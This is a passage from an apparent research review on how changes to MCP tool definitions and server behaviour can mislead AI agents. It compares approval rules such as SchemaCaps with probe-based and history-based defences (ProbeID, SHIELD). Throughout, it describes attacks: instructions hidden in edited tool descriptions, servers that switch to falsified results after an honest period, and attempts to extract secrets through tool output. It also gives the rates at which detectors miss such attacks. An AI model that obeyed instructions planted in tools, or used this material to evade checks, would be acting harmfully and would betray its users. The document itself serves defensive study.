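The clearest case against relying on compatibility is Desktop Commander, the server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` argument, which accepts any string. The release notes, *DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, describe this as a convenience, for example for Windows users who want to switch between PowerShell and Command Prompt. Every old call stayed valid, so a client that requires new approval only when a change breaks old calls would have kept the existing approval.

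Suppose a user had approved the tool on condition that the client block `del`, which deletes files in Command Prompt. An agent that can choose PowerShell can delete the same files with `Remove-Item`, which the block does not cover. The compatibility test misses this danger because it checks old calls, and nobody could make this call before. There is no sign of ill intent, and the publisher evidently had security in mind, since the same release started blocking potentially dangerous commands by default.

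A compatibility test also detects changes that have little to do with consent. If `send_notice` stops accepting texts over 500 characters, some old calls will fail, and the agent may be unable to finish the job. This is useful to know, but the user has no reason to withdraw permission from a tool because it now does less.

### How SchemaCaps decides

As Ameur and colleagues use the term, an argument carries authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, where it sends data, on whose behalf it acts, or how it runs. Examples are `shell` and a web address to which a tool posts its results. Search filters, page numbers and free text do not carry authority. In the supplier example, `recipient` and `copy_to` carry authority, but `text` does not.

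The client keeps its own list of harmless arguments and ignores any claim by the server that an argument is harmless. It treats any argument missing from the list as carrying authority, so a client with no list treats every argument that way. The researchers also tried a program that guessed from names which arguments carried authority. About a quarter of the arguments it flagged were harmless, and it missed at least 40% of those that carried authority. In one staged test, it missed new permitted values for a deployment tool's `env` argument because "env" was not on its list of suspicious names. Two of the researchers labelled 176 arguments separately and agreed on 84%, so the distinction is not obvious to people either.

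The rule compares the values that take effect, including those of arguments the agent leaves out. Kim and Kang give an example from Microsoft's Azure server. In one test version, a call that didn't specify network access requested a resource open to the public network. The next version added an argument for this with a default of "false", so the same call requested a resource closed to the public network. Comparing only the written arguments would miss this change. The rule therefore gives each omitted argument an effective value, which is its declared default, or ⊥ if the server decides. It treats an empty string and `null` as distinct values.

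Ameur and colleagues apply the earlier test for widening, π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S], to these effective values, and call a change that passes it non-amplifying. K contains every argument that carries authority, plus any unlisted arguments the schema allows. The test compares combinations of values, which matters when a schema links its arguments. Suppose a tool requires either an `id` or a `full_path`, and then stops requiring them. The agent can now leave out both, which lets the server decide what the tool acts on. Checking each argument alone would miss this change, because the agent could already leave out either one. Checking arguments one at a time is safe only if the old schema allowed every combination of their values.

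When a server publishes a new definition, the client follows these steps. Suspending a tool means holding it, as a pinning client does after a mismatch, and asking the user.

1. If the server's identity has changed, suspend the tool.
2. If the client's own list now marks as harmless an argument that the approval covered, suspend it.
3. If the server has dropped a read-only hint, or has newly marked the tool as destructive or as reaching outside parties, suspend it.
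4. If the schema is the same and only the description or title has changed, keep the approval and stop.
5. If the old schema links its arguments, or the client cannot resolve a reference in it, suspend the tool because the answer is unknown.
6. Look at each argument not marked as harmless. Suspend the tool if the argument is new and the old schema rejected unlisted arguments, if it has become optional, if it now accepts `null`, if its default has changed, or if it has disappeared although it was compulsory or had a default. Do the same if the schema starts to accept unlisted arguments, or declares one with values it did not allow for unlisted arguments before.
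7. Check that each argument's new range of values lies within the old one. Suspend the tool unless the answer is a definite yes.
8. Otherwise, record the new schema as the approved one and add a signed entry to a log.

The user can then approve the new version, refuse it, or approve it with a tighter policy, for example that `copy_to` must stay empty.

The third step requires a new approval when a tool's hints change to indicate more risk, but not when `readOnlyHint` is wrongly changed to `true` and the schema stays the same. A client that uses hints to decide when to prompt the user, as Codex CLI does, should ask for approval when a hint changes in either direction.

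### The rules applied to the supplier example

Suppose again that the schema of `send_notice` rejects unlisted arguments. The five changes from earlier then come out as follows:

| Change | Pin the whole definition | Compatibility | SchemaCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded description | Ask | Keep approval | Keep approval |
| `text` limited to 500 characters | Ask | Ask | Keep approval |
| New optional `copy_to` | Ask | Keep approval | Ask |
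| Description requests bank details | Ask | Keep approval | Keep approval |
| Balance returned in cents | Keep approval | Keep approval | Keep approval |

Before the change, `copy_to` could have only one effective value, because no call could include it. Afterwards it can be any string:

π_copy_to[S] = {⊥}, π_copy_to[S′] = {⊥} ∪ {all strings}

The larger set does not fit inside the smaller one, so the client asks for a new approval. If the old schema accepted unlisted arguments, SchemaCaps does not detect `copy_to`, and neither would any other comparison of schemas. A client could fix this by refusing to send undeclared arguments and comparing schemas as if they accepted only declared ones. This would break tools that depend on free-form arguments, so the client would need exceptions.

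The 500-character limit, by contrast, narrows what the tool accepts. The tool used to accept strings of any length, so the new range lies within the old one and the client keeps the approval. The next notice over 500 characters will fail, and the approval system will not have warned the user.

### What the proof covers

The machine-checked result about chains of changes holds only if each step satisfies the condition and the set of arguments stays fixed. A separate program compares schemas to decide whether a step satisfies the condition, and Ameur and colleagues have only tested that program. They also support their treatment of omitted and unlisted arguments with written reasoning and tests rather than a machine-checked proof.

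No program can settle the comparison for every possible pair of schemas. The researchers used an existing library, jsonsubschema, which gave wrong answers on four of 17 trial pairs. It accepted a change that let a true-or-false argument take either value when the old schema had allowed only one. They corrected this case and added a random search for calls that only the new schema accepts. If the search finds one, the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

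For a stricter test, they generated 600 changes to artificial schemas small enough for a computer to work out the right answer by trying every value. Of these changes, 330 gave the agent new authority, but the version of the rule that the conference's reviewers had seen did not require a new approval for 27 of them. In 24 of those cases, the new schema had removed an argument that was compulsory or had a default. If `send_notice` lost its `recipient` argument, for example, the server would choose who received each notice, which the user never agreed to. Such cases are easy to miss because a tool with fewer arguments appears to offer less. The other three cases involved an argument that the old schema allowed only in a more limited form.

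The corrected rule let none of the 330 through, and none of 333 in a second set, where the reviewed version had missed 33. These results are weak evidence about large schemas, which the test mostly left out, and no evidence about limits on string length, such as the one in the supplier example. The researchers had also been checking the rule against real servers with a second program, but it shared the rule's main blind spot and so could not have exposed it. In the data from those servers, at least, the correction did not change the number of questions asked under the default setting, which treats every argument as carrying authority.

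### How many questions each rule raises

Ameur and colleagues then ran the rules on 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. Some of the servers were official reference servers, and the rest were among the most downloaded from other publishers. Between one sampled release and the next, 1,197 tools changed their input schema. In 580 of these cases, including the 412 widenings mentioned earlier, every old call stayed valid.

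| Rule | Questions about existing tools | With 907 new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | 2,911 |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | 2,104 |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | 1,552 |
| Compatibility | 617 | 1,524 |

SchemaCaps and compatibility produce almost the same number of questions, but mostly about different changes. All 412 compatible widenings trigger a question under SchemaCaps, but none do under compatibility. Roughly 380 of the 617 changes that broke old calls trigger no question under SchemaCaps. A client that switched from compatibility to SchemaCaps would interrupt its users only slightly more often, and for better reasons.

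A simpler rule would be to ask for approval whenever the new schema accepts a call that was invalid under the old one. This would have led to 693 approval requests, more than with SchemaCaps. It would still have let seven widenings through, because the rule doesn't account for what happens when an agent omits an argument.

Many of the 412 widenings are probably harmless, because the rule treated every argument as carrying authority. By the researchers' own labels, at least 76 of the changes added or widened an argument that does carry authority. These cases are concentrated in a few servers. The name-guessing program flagged 84 changes, all in six servers, and 62 of them were in just two. One of those two servers automates mobile phones and added two file-path arguments to 37 tools. The official servers had no such changes. The pilot therefore shows that dangerous compatible changes occur,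 but not how common they are across MCP.

If the questions were spread evenly over the 39 servers and 21 months, a user with ten servers would face about 19 a month under SchemaCaps and 36 under full pinning, counting new tools. The true figures could be higher, because the researchers sampled at most 20 releases of each server. New tools account for more than half of the SchemaCaps total, and no improvement in schema handling would reduce that part. A client could group questions, though. If the phone server added its two arguments to all 37 tools at once, the user would need to see only one question.

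Judging each call separately is another way to ask for fewer approvals. Kim and Kang tested six calls that were waiting when GitHub's server changed version. After the change, three of them would have created public repositories instead of private ones. Insisting on the original version blocked all six calls, while accepting the other version let them all through. Their system completed the three safe calls and blocked the rest. The system needs the server's source code and a human-reviewed analysis of that code, which a client seldom has for a remote tool.

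### Whether people read the questions

A new approval protects the user only if the user reads it, and evidence suggests that users often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a coding study with 1,053 hired testers, in which one permission prompt in each session was replaced with an obviously dangerous command. Overall, 13.6% of the testers refused the command, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, Anthropic's interest in the result does not easily explain why refusals fell as testers saw more prompts.

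Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence that users are careless, because most of the commands are presumably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do consider some requests.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about approval prompts. Of the 107 who answered this part, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which people tend to understate. However, 63.6% said they look harder at unexpected requests, which is mildly encouraging because a question about a changed tool is usually unexpected.

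One study does not support the idea that a client can fix bad approvals just by asking less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who were asked to approve every action allowed 40.3% of those seven. Others first set standing rules and then saw only 10.9 prompts on average, yet they approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect, because their own rules determined which actions they were asked about, and Yan assigned some later recruits to this group without randomising.

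The content of the question probably matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval played a part in 80 and an uninformative prompt in 31. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine and doesn't show what the script does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in current products are likewise a bare command on a single line. SchemaCaps at least identifies the argument that caused the question, so a client could write "`send_notice` can now copy each notice to an address the agent chooses". It is unknown whether users would decide well on such a prompt. Ameur and colleagues did not test this, and they concede that 645 questions "still invite rubber-stamping".

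### The rule for browser extensions

Browsers have dealt with the same problem for years with extensions, which are small programs that add features. An extension declares the permissions it needs, such as access to the user's history. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, if an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission. Chrome installs other updates without notifying the user.

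Chrome is also designed to keep these interruptions rare. According to *Extension Permissions*, a document from the open-source project behind Chrome, Chromium, the browser shows no warning for relatively harmless permissions, such as local storage, or for permissions that an earlier one already implies. For example, an extension with access to all Google sites can add access to Google Maps without a new warning.

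Chrome compares an extension's permissions with everything the user has ever granted it. If an extension drops a permission in version 2 and restores it in version 3, a user who accepted version 1 sees no prompt. SchemaCaps compares with the currently approved schema, so the user would be asked again if a tool dropped `copy_to` and later restored it. Chrome's choice reduces prompts but leaves old permissions available to whoever controls the extension next. Oliver's *PSA*, a notice about Chrome 130, announced that users would now see the full set of granted permissions, partly because an extension could silently regain one it had dropped.

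Disabling an extension can lose its publisher many users. Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes an update that needed to let a website open two pop-up windows. The only permission that allowed this also covered the camera, microphone and location. Chrome disabled the extension for everyone, and it lost 50,000 users in a few days, when it normally lost about 700 a day. Maddock then made the permission optional, so that the extension would request it only when a user needed it. Chrome's rule worked in that it pushed a well-meaning developer to ask for less, but users had to judge a request much broader than its purpose.

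Firefox is gentler, because users who decline an extension's new permissions don't receive the update, as Mozilla's *Extensions in Firefox 77* (2020) explains. A client can offer the same choice for a server on the user's own computer, but seldom for a remote one. Mozilla also observed that repeated prompts could overwhelm users, and it encouraged optional permissions.

Chrome enforces permissions, so an extension without camera access cannot use the camera. A tool's input schema limits what the agent can send, but not what the server does with it. Chrome's developers also maintain a fixed list of permissions and know what each one allows, while any server can invent an argument called `mode` without the client knowing what it does. A client that copies the browser rule therefore gets a weaker guarantee and has to treat many more unknown cases as dangerous.

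### The problem of descriptions

Under SchemaCaps, the client stops at the fourth step, so it allows the request for suppliers' bank details without asking for a new approval. This is the main objection to the rule, because an attacker can put instructions to the model in the description.

Ameur and colleagues accept the point. They exclude instructions in descriptions from the threats that SchemaCaps addresses, and they note that a server can hide a change in behaviour behind an edited description or a narrowing, either of which would have prompted a question under pinning. They call this "the price of its lower cost". SchemaCaps raises 1,359 fewer questions than full pinning, and 807 of those (59%) concern changes to descriptions and titles alone.

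A client could use SchemaCaps for schemas and also ask about every edited description. In the pilot, this would have taken at least 1,452 questions (645 + 807), and more if some of the schema changes that SchemaCaps accepts came with edited descriptions. Full pinning needed 2,004 questions, so the combination would have saved at most 28% of them.

An automated check could reduce the number of approval requests by passing only suspicious edits to the user. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) reports that trained classifiers were good at distinguishing malicious descriptions from harmless ones, but other results are much worse. In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026), one detector flagged every harmless description, because tool descriptions read like instructions. The best detector caught only 6.36% of the descriptions that the researchers had optimised to deceive agents. *MalTool*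 (2026) found that two scanners flagged between 30% and over 50% of harmless tools in most categories.

Even a scanner with a 30% false-alarm rate would reduce the number of prompts. If it had screened the 807 edits, and all were harmless, users would have seen about 242 of them, bringing the total to 887 prompts. But a careful attacker can write text that the scanner accepts. Such scanners judge a description in isolation, while a client still has the approved text and can look only for new instructions. A separate model without access to tools or private data could do this check, so hostile text could mislead it into a wrong verdict but not into making a harmful call.

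Someone could also review edits once on behalf of many users. Bharti counted 38.7 changed descriptions a day in the official registry during the last month of observation, and a small team could read that many. The registry does not hold tool descriptions, though, and there might be far more edits to those.

A different approach is to keep giving the model the approved text. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a version for organisations that was not among the products Ameur and colleagues surveyed. Once an administrator approves a server, ChatGPT works from a frozen copy of its tools and their inputs. New tools stay off by default, and the administrator sees a marked-up comparison of any changes to existing tools before accepting them. Every change still needs approval, but only from one person, who can review it when convenient.

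Freezing makes a widening much less urgent. A model that has never seen `copy_to` has no reason to fill it in, and a request for bank details in the new description never reaches it. But OpenAI warns that calls can fail when the live tool no longer matches the copy, and that nobody notifies the administrator. The frozen text can also be wrong without producing an error. If the operator switches `get_balance` to cents and updates the description, a model that still reads the old description will overstate every remaining balance a hundredfold.

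## Changes in behaviour behind an unchanged definition

Neither pinning nor freezing helps when `get_balance` switches from euros to cents and its definition stays the same. No check that takes only the definition as input can detect the switch, because that input is identical before and after. This applies equally to a hash, a schema comparison and a language model reading the prose.

Chen and colleagues tested this on recorded answers from real web services. They placed a genuine tool among eight impostors that copied its definition but returned altered answers. A client that chose among the tools matching a pinned hash found the genuine one about 10% of the time, about the same as guessing at random. A client that compared the tools' answers with recorded ones found it about 95% of the time.

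To catch such a change, a client has to check the tool's results against a reference. It can send test calls whose correct answers it already knows, or compare each result with the tool's earlier ones.

### Test calls with known answers

ProbeID, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, relies on test calls, or probes. When the client first accepts a tool, a program generates calls that the input schema allows, including some with extreme values and some without optional arguments. The client sends these calls while it still trusts the tool and stores the answers. Later, before relying on the tool again, it repeats a random selection of the calls and compares the new answers with the stored ones.

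Two answers can differ for trivial reasons, so the client first puts them in a standard form. It drops twelve kinds of field that change constantly, such as timestamps and request numbers, sorts the remaining fields and rounds decimals to six places. It then computes the distance between the two answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Two single values have distance 0 if they are equal and 1 otherwise. For an answer with several fields, the distance is the average over the fields, and a missing field counts as 1. A change from success to an error also adds to the distance.

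Suppose the client keeps a test supplier whose balance never changes. The stored answer is

```json
{"supplier": "Test Ltd", "balance": 1250, "currency": "EUR"}
```

and after the switch to cents the tool returns the same record with a balance of 125000. One field in three differs, so the distance is 1/3. The client averages such distances over all its probes. If only one server offers the tool, the client accepts it when the average is at most

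s + √(log(2/δ) / 2m)

Here *m* is the number of probes, δ is the chance of error that the client tolerates, and *s* is the distance between two sets of answers that the tool gave at the start. If the tool always gives the same answers to the same probes, *s* is 0. The square root allows for random variation in the sample and shrinks as the number of probes grows. With δ = 0.05, it drops below 1/3 at 17 probes, so the client needs 17 test suppliers to reject the version that returns cents. Each supplier needs a nonzero balance, because zero euros is also zero cents.

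The client could instead count any difference between two answers as a distance of 1. Two probes would then be enough. This stricter comparison works well for tools that always give the same answer to the same request, but poorly when answers contain a changing field that the standard form doesn't remove. In one test with such fields, it identified the genuine tool among five candidates only 8% of the time, compared with 95% for the averaged distance.

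A language model with 32 billion parameters, given the same answers to compare, chose about as accurately as ProbeID. It took 3.4 seconds per decision on a graphics processor, while ProbeID's arithmetic took about 3.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. On a slow remote server, running the probes would take longer than either.

When several servers offer the same definition, ProbeID selects the one whose answers are nearest to the recorded ones. It abstains if the nearest is too far from them, or if the two nearest are too close together to tell apart. The client can then ask the user or go without the tool.

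### How many probes a choice needs

Chen and colleagues prove that the nearest candidate is the right one with probability at least 1 − δ if

m > (2/γ²) log(2(n+k)/δ)

In this formula, *m* is the number of probes sent to each candidate, *n* is the number of tools originally in the registry, and *k* is the number of impostors added to it, so there are at most *n* + *k* candidates. The logarithm is natural. The margin γ is the difference between the genuine tool's average distance from the recorded answers and the closest wrong candidate's average distance from them. Both averages are over all the calls that the client might draw.

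The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that an average over *m* random probes misses the true average by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). With *n* + *k* candidates, the chance that at least one average misses by that much is at most 2(*n* + *k*)e^(−2mε²). If every average is within γ/2 of its true value, the genuine tool must come out nearest. Setting ε = γ/2, requiring the total chance of a miss to be below δ, and solving for *m* gives the bound.

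For ten candidates, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, the calculation is

(2/0.25) × log(20/0.05) = 8 × 5.99 ≈ 47.9

so the client needs 48 probes. For γ = 0.1, the factor of 8 becomes 200 and the client needs 1,199. The number of candidates matters much less: with 20 instead of ten, the 48 probes become 54. But every candidate has to answer every probe, so the ten-candidate cases take 480 and 11,990 calls in total.

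The attacker largely determines the margin. A server that alters one answer in a hundred has a margin of at most 0.01, and the bound then requires almost 120,000 probes. This is a worst-case figure, and fewer probes are often enough in practice. The proof also assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates, that the client draws its probes at random, and that one probe doesn't affect the answer to another.

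The server must not be able to predict the probes either. If it answers a share ρ of possible calls correctly, it passes *m* random probes with probability ρᵐ. With ρ = 0.9, the probability of passing 29 probes is less than 5%. But if a client always sends the same probes, the server can learn them and answer only those correctly.

### ProbeID in a working agent

Chen and colleagues then gave an agent 16 tasks from a public benchmark that use tools for mathematics, unit conversion, medical formulas and scientific computing. Modified servers kept the original names and definitions but returned altered values from some tools. To identify the wrong values, the researchers also sent the agent's calls to the genuine server wherever they could compare the answers. They called a task tainted if the agent received at least one wrong value.

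| | No check | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tainted tasks | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

Two further runs of each arrangement gave the same numbers of tainted tasks. When the servers were genuine, ProbeID refused nothing.

The remaining wrong values came from two tools that ProbeID's probes could not test properly. One calculates the determinant of a matrix the agent has stored by name. The probes named matrices that had not been stored, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error. The other tool converts a list of measurements. The generator could make only seven different probes for it, and none used an affected kind of unit. Repeating these probes would not help, but someone who understood the tools could write better ones, for example by storing a matrix first.

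The agent scored 100% on the benchmark's own measure of success in every arrangement, including the one in which 15 of 16 tasks were tainted. A user who checked only whether the agent had finished would not have noticed the problem either.

ProbeID needed many extra calls to protect the agent. With genuine servers, the agent made 1,417 calls of its own while ProbeID made 135,111, or about 500 per check. The stricter comparison did nearly as well with at most 32 probes per check. It let through 22 wrong values in eight tasks and used 8,412 probe calls under attack, compared with 126,428 for the averaged distance. The result is encouraging, but the researchers chose this setting after seeing earlier results and ran it only once under attack.

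The eleven-week study of 59 real tools mentioned earlier also used recorded probes. Seven tools changed at a fixed version number, including the three weather tools. A fourth recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. Its distance from the first recording was 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55 days, while two other tools on the same server did not change. The last three changed when the researchers reinstalled the tools' servers at the same versions, because the servers depended on a library whose version was not fixed, and its newer release worded error messages differently. None of the seven changes is evidence of an attack.

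Detecting a change in a long series of measurements is also easier than deciding whether to refuse a tool. When Chen and colleagues applied ProbeID's stricter comparison to the last set of measurements, it refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the other four had only one recorded probe. With one probe, the allowance for chance variation exceeds the largest possible distance, so the tool always passes.

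### Comparing a tool with its own history

A client can avoid the extra calls by learning from the ones the agent makes anyway. This is the idea behind SHIELD, a defence that Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) present in *TrustShiftProbe* along with a set of attacks to test it. Their attacker controls a server that returns correct results at first and switches to false ones at call number *N*. If r_t is the correct result of call *t*, and A is the attacker's alteration, the server returns

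r_t for t < N, and A(r_t) for t ≥ N

SHIELD sits between the server and the agent and uses the early results as a baseline. It examines each later result in up to three stages:

1. It looks for changes in structure, such as an empty result where earlier ones had content, or a field that has lost its value.
2. It compares numbers, field names and record counts with their usual range.
3. It asks a language model whether the result is plausible, given an earlier example, the task and the thing the agent asked about.

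If a stage raises a serious enough objection, SHIELD blocks the result and the agent receives an error instead.

In the supplier example, suppose the middle half of the first 17 balances lies between €400 and €1,600. If the 18th lookup returns 125000, the second stage should block it because it is far outside that range. But a supplier owed €9 would now appear to be owed €900, which looks normal.

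The researchers generated 360 tasks, ten for each combination of nine attacks and four subject areas: finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. They ran the tasks with six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's final answer adopted the server's falsified information, and included only runs in which the agent had received an altered result. Without SHIELD, the attacks succeeded in 69.5% of these runs, ranging from 60.2% for GPT-5 to 74.1% for GPT-4.1. With SHIELD, the average fell to 42.7%. These main results use objections from the first two stages only.

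SHIELD also raised false alarms on 7.7% of calls. At that rate, an agent looking up 40 balances would lose about three correct results. That seems tolerable if the client can repeat a lookup or ask a person, but false alarms would be far more frequent than questions about a changed definition.

The effect of SHIELD depended heavily on the attack. The table gives simple averages of the six models' success rates:

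| What the server does after the switch | Without SHIELD | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds results | 99% | 99% |
| Cuts results short, as if another service had failed | 53% | 37% |
| Removes labels that call for data to be kept private | 91% | 42% |
| Simulates a partly failed authorisation and omits the restrictions on the data | 94% | 37% |
| Returns genuine data about the wrong entity | 91% | 74% |
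| Reverses the meaning of a result | 88% | 39% |
| Alters values gradually | 77% | 40% |
| Tries to obtain local secrets in one step | 9% | 7% |
| Tries to collect secrets in pieces through several calls | 24% | 12% |

SHIELD cannot defeat the attack in the first row, because detecting missing data doesn't restore it, but it can stop the agent from repeating a hopeless call. Its effect also varied by subject area. SHIELD reduced the attack success rate from 73.8% to 28.9% in finance, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% for code repositories. Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the large answers that repository tools return, which vary more and make a false value harder to detect.

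### False data and requests for secrets

Attempts to extract secrets failed far more often than attempts to pass off false data. Rostamzadeh and colleagues' explanation is that developers train models to resist commands in a tool's output, but the models still accept the data in that output as true. An agent that asked for a balance and received a false number can use it and continue its task as usual. To give away a password, the agent has to do something the user never requested, which it was trained to avoid.

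The explanation fits most of the table, with two qualifications. Collecting secrets in pieces succeeded in 55% of runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and never with GPT-5, so resistance to it varies greatly between models. The two attacks that removed privacy labels or restrictions succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though their aim included leaking data. In these attacks, the server left out the notice of what to withhold and didn't ask the agent to reveal anything. Attacks seem to have been hard when the agent had to follow a suspicious instruction, whether or not they ended in a leak.

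An agent that accepts a wrong result from a tool is not always being careless. If its only source of suppliers' balances returns €1,520 instead of €1,250, and both figures are plausible, the agent cannot detect the error by reasoning alone and would need a second source.

The same difficulty explains why genuine data about the wrong entity was so hard to catch. Suppose the agent asks for supplier A's balance and the server returns supplier B's. The result has the right structure, the number falls in the usual range, and the details are consistent because they come from a real record. SHIELD's first two stages have little to detect, and the attack still succeeded 74% of the time. If the record includes B's name, a client can compare it with the name in the request, which is the kind of check SHIELD's third stage makes. But the server can also put A's name on B's record, and then only another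 source would expose the substitution.

A test call can help here because its correct answer is already on file. Requesting the balance of `Test Ltd` would reveal the substitution if the server returned another supplier's record there too. A server that substitutes records for only a few real suppliers would still pass the test.

### Whether an honest period disarms the model

Rostamzadeh and colleagues also argue that a model would refuse the same false result far more readily on the first call, and that their attacks' high success rate is therefore "direct evidence" that the honest period makes the model less wary. If this were right, an agent would be most at risk from the tools it had used longest.

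The paper doesn't include the comparison needed to support the claim. Its model of the attack includes the case *N* = 0, in which the server returns false results from the first call, but the researchers report no results for it. They varied *N* between tasks but didn't report success rates for different values, and they leave the effect of timing to future work. The 69.5% success rate after an honest period shows that the period didn't prevent the attacks, but not that it made them more likely to succeed.

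Other experiments suggest that models often accept false results even without an earlier period of correct ones. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results of every web search, so their agents never had such a period. When the false answer was plausible, 14 models adopted it in 68.0% of cases on average. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, did so about half the time. The closeness of 68.0% to 69.5% is a coincidence, since the tasks, models and counting methods all differed. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model accepts false results only after a run of correct ones.

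*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion, though it tested older models. On questions that require facts from several pages, GPT-4o scored 52.7 out of 100 when its searches returned no evidence and 2.8 when they always returned text from the wrong pages. It did much better when only the first result was wrong. So for GPT-4o, at least, false results did the most damage when they continued, and no correct results came before them.

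Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for an item's colour code and let it abstain. The conversations contained no record of earlier correct lookups. The model adopted a false code from a tool result in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. In a separate run, the model could check the code with a second, reliable tool. It did so every time and adopted none of the 96 false codes. The two set-ups differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a second source may matter more than the tool's past behaviour.

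A run of correct results might still make an agent more likely to accept a later false one, and none of these experiments rules that out. To test this, researchers could run the same 360 tasks with the false result on the first call and then after, say, three, six and nine correct ones. They would also need a version in which the earlier correct results came from a different server, to separate the effect of the server's record from that of a longer conversation.

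Accurate early results can get a tool through its first review, but they also help the defender. SHIELD learns what is normal from these results, so it may detect when a server later starts returning false ones. A server that returns false results from the first call can corrupt the baseline, and SHIELD would then treat false results as normal. ProbeID has the same weakness if the tool was already giving false answers when the client recorded them.

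### Limits of behavioural checks

Neither ProbeID nor SHIELD can detect an effect that leaves the tool's answer unchanged. Comparing the replies of `postmark-mcp` with recorded ones would never have revealed the blind copies. If the client runs the server on the user's own computer, it can also monitor what the server does. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a system in which a language model compares recent activity with a baseline and scores the drift from 1 to 5. Besides changes in output, its warning signs include contact with a new internet address, writing to a file and starting another program. Such monitoring would catch much spyware, but probably not the blind copies, because they went out through the same email service as the legitimate messages. The client can't observe this activity on a remote server.

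Slow changes are a particular problem for methods that rely on recent history, such as SHIELD. Rostamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a patient attacker could keep each step below its threshold. ProbeID is better protected because it always compares with the original recording, so small steps add up, as they did for the documentation tool. It is more likely to miss a change that affects few calls or a small part of a large answer. When Chen and colleagues altered the answers to one call in twenty, 14 of the 22 altered tools still passed, even when ProbeID used all 512 recorded probes. In another test, changing one value in an answer with 40 records produced a distance of only 0.002.

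A stricter threshold catches more of these changes but also rejects more improvements. Chen and colleagues later devised a rule that rejected all the altered versions in the one-in-twenty test, but it also rejected every legitimate update they tried that changed an answer. After such a rejection, the client has to decide to trust the updated tool again and record new answers from it.

Tools that keep a record of earlier calls cause problems for both methods. If a counter adds one with each call, repeating a probe never returns the same answer. Chen and colleagues solved this by starting a fresh copy of the server for each test. That works for software on the user's own computer, but the operator of a remote server would have to offer a way to reset it. SHIELD's baseline can go out of date for a similar reason. After an agent marks 17 invoices as paid, their balances should differ from what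 the tool returned before.

Test calls also take time. A full check of one weather tool took about four minutes, because the service allowed only one call per second and each call took longer than a second. Hundreds of test calls would also be expensive if the operator charged for each one.

Probing can be dangerous for tools that act on the world. The client can safely repeat a call to `get_balance`, but each probe of `send_notice` sends somebody a notice. Chen and colleagues recommend a sandbox or a dry-run mode for such tools. But an attacker who operates the server can keep the dry run correct and change only the real call. The client could instead send test notices to an address that the user controls, which would confirm that the right text arrives but would not reveal a blind copy.

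SHIELD needs no test calls, but it examines a result only after the server has carried out the call. Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested it only on lookup tasks, where blocking a false result can still protect the agent's answer. With `send_notice`, the notice has already gone out before SHIELD can examine the result.

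## Whether agents notice changes by themselves

An agent can still catch a change that gets past the client's checks, because it reads every result with the user's task in mind. A bookkeeper would question a balance of €125,000 for a supplier whose balance is usually around €1,250. Whether a model would do the same depends on four abilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose `get_balance` has switched to cents and returns 125000 for the 18th supplier. Noticing means registering that the result is odd. Diagnosing means working out that the unit has changed, not the debt. Adapting means changing course so that the task still succeeds, here by dividing by 100. Flagging means telling the user or a supervising system.

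An agent can do some of these without the others:

| What the agent does | Notices | Diagnoses | Adapts | Flags | Remaining notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies 125000 into the notice | No | No | No | No | Wrong |
| Repeats the lookup, gets the same figure and uses it | Yes | No | No | No | Wrong |
| Divides by 100 and carries on | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Right |
| Divides by 100 and tells the user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right |
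| Stops and reports an implausible balance | Yes | No | No | Yes | Unsent |

If a benchmark checks only whether the notices are right, an agent that divides by 100 gets full marks whether or not it tells the user. An agent that stops and reports fails, even though that may have been the best choice available. An agent can also get full marks without noticing anything, for instance when the server only adds an optional `copy_to`.

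### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, October 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring noticing by itself. Six models made 1,920 attempts at 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel, in simulated environments. The models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning and a non-reasoning model from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3.

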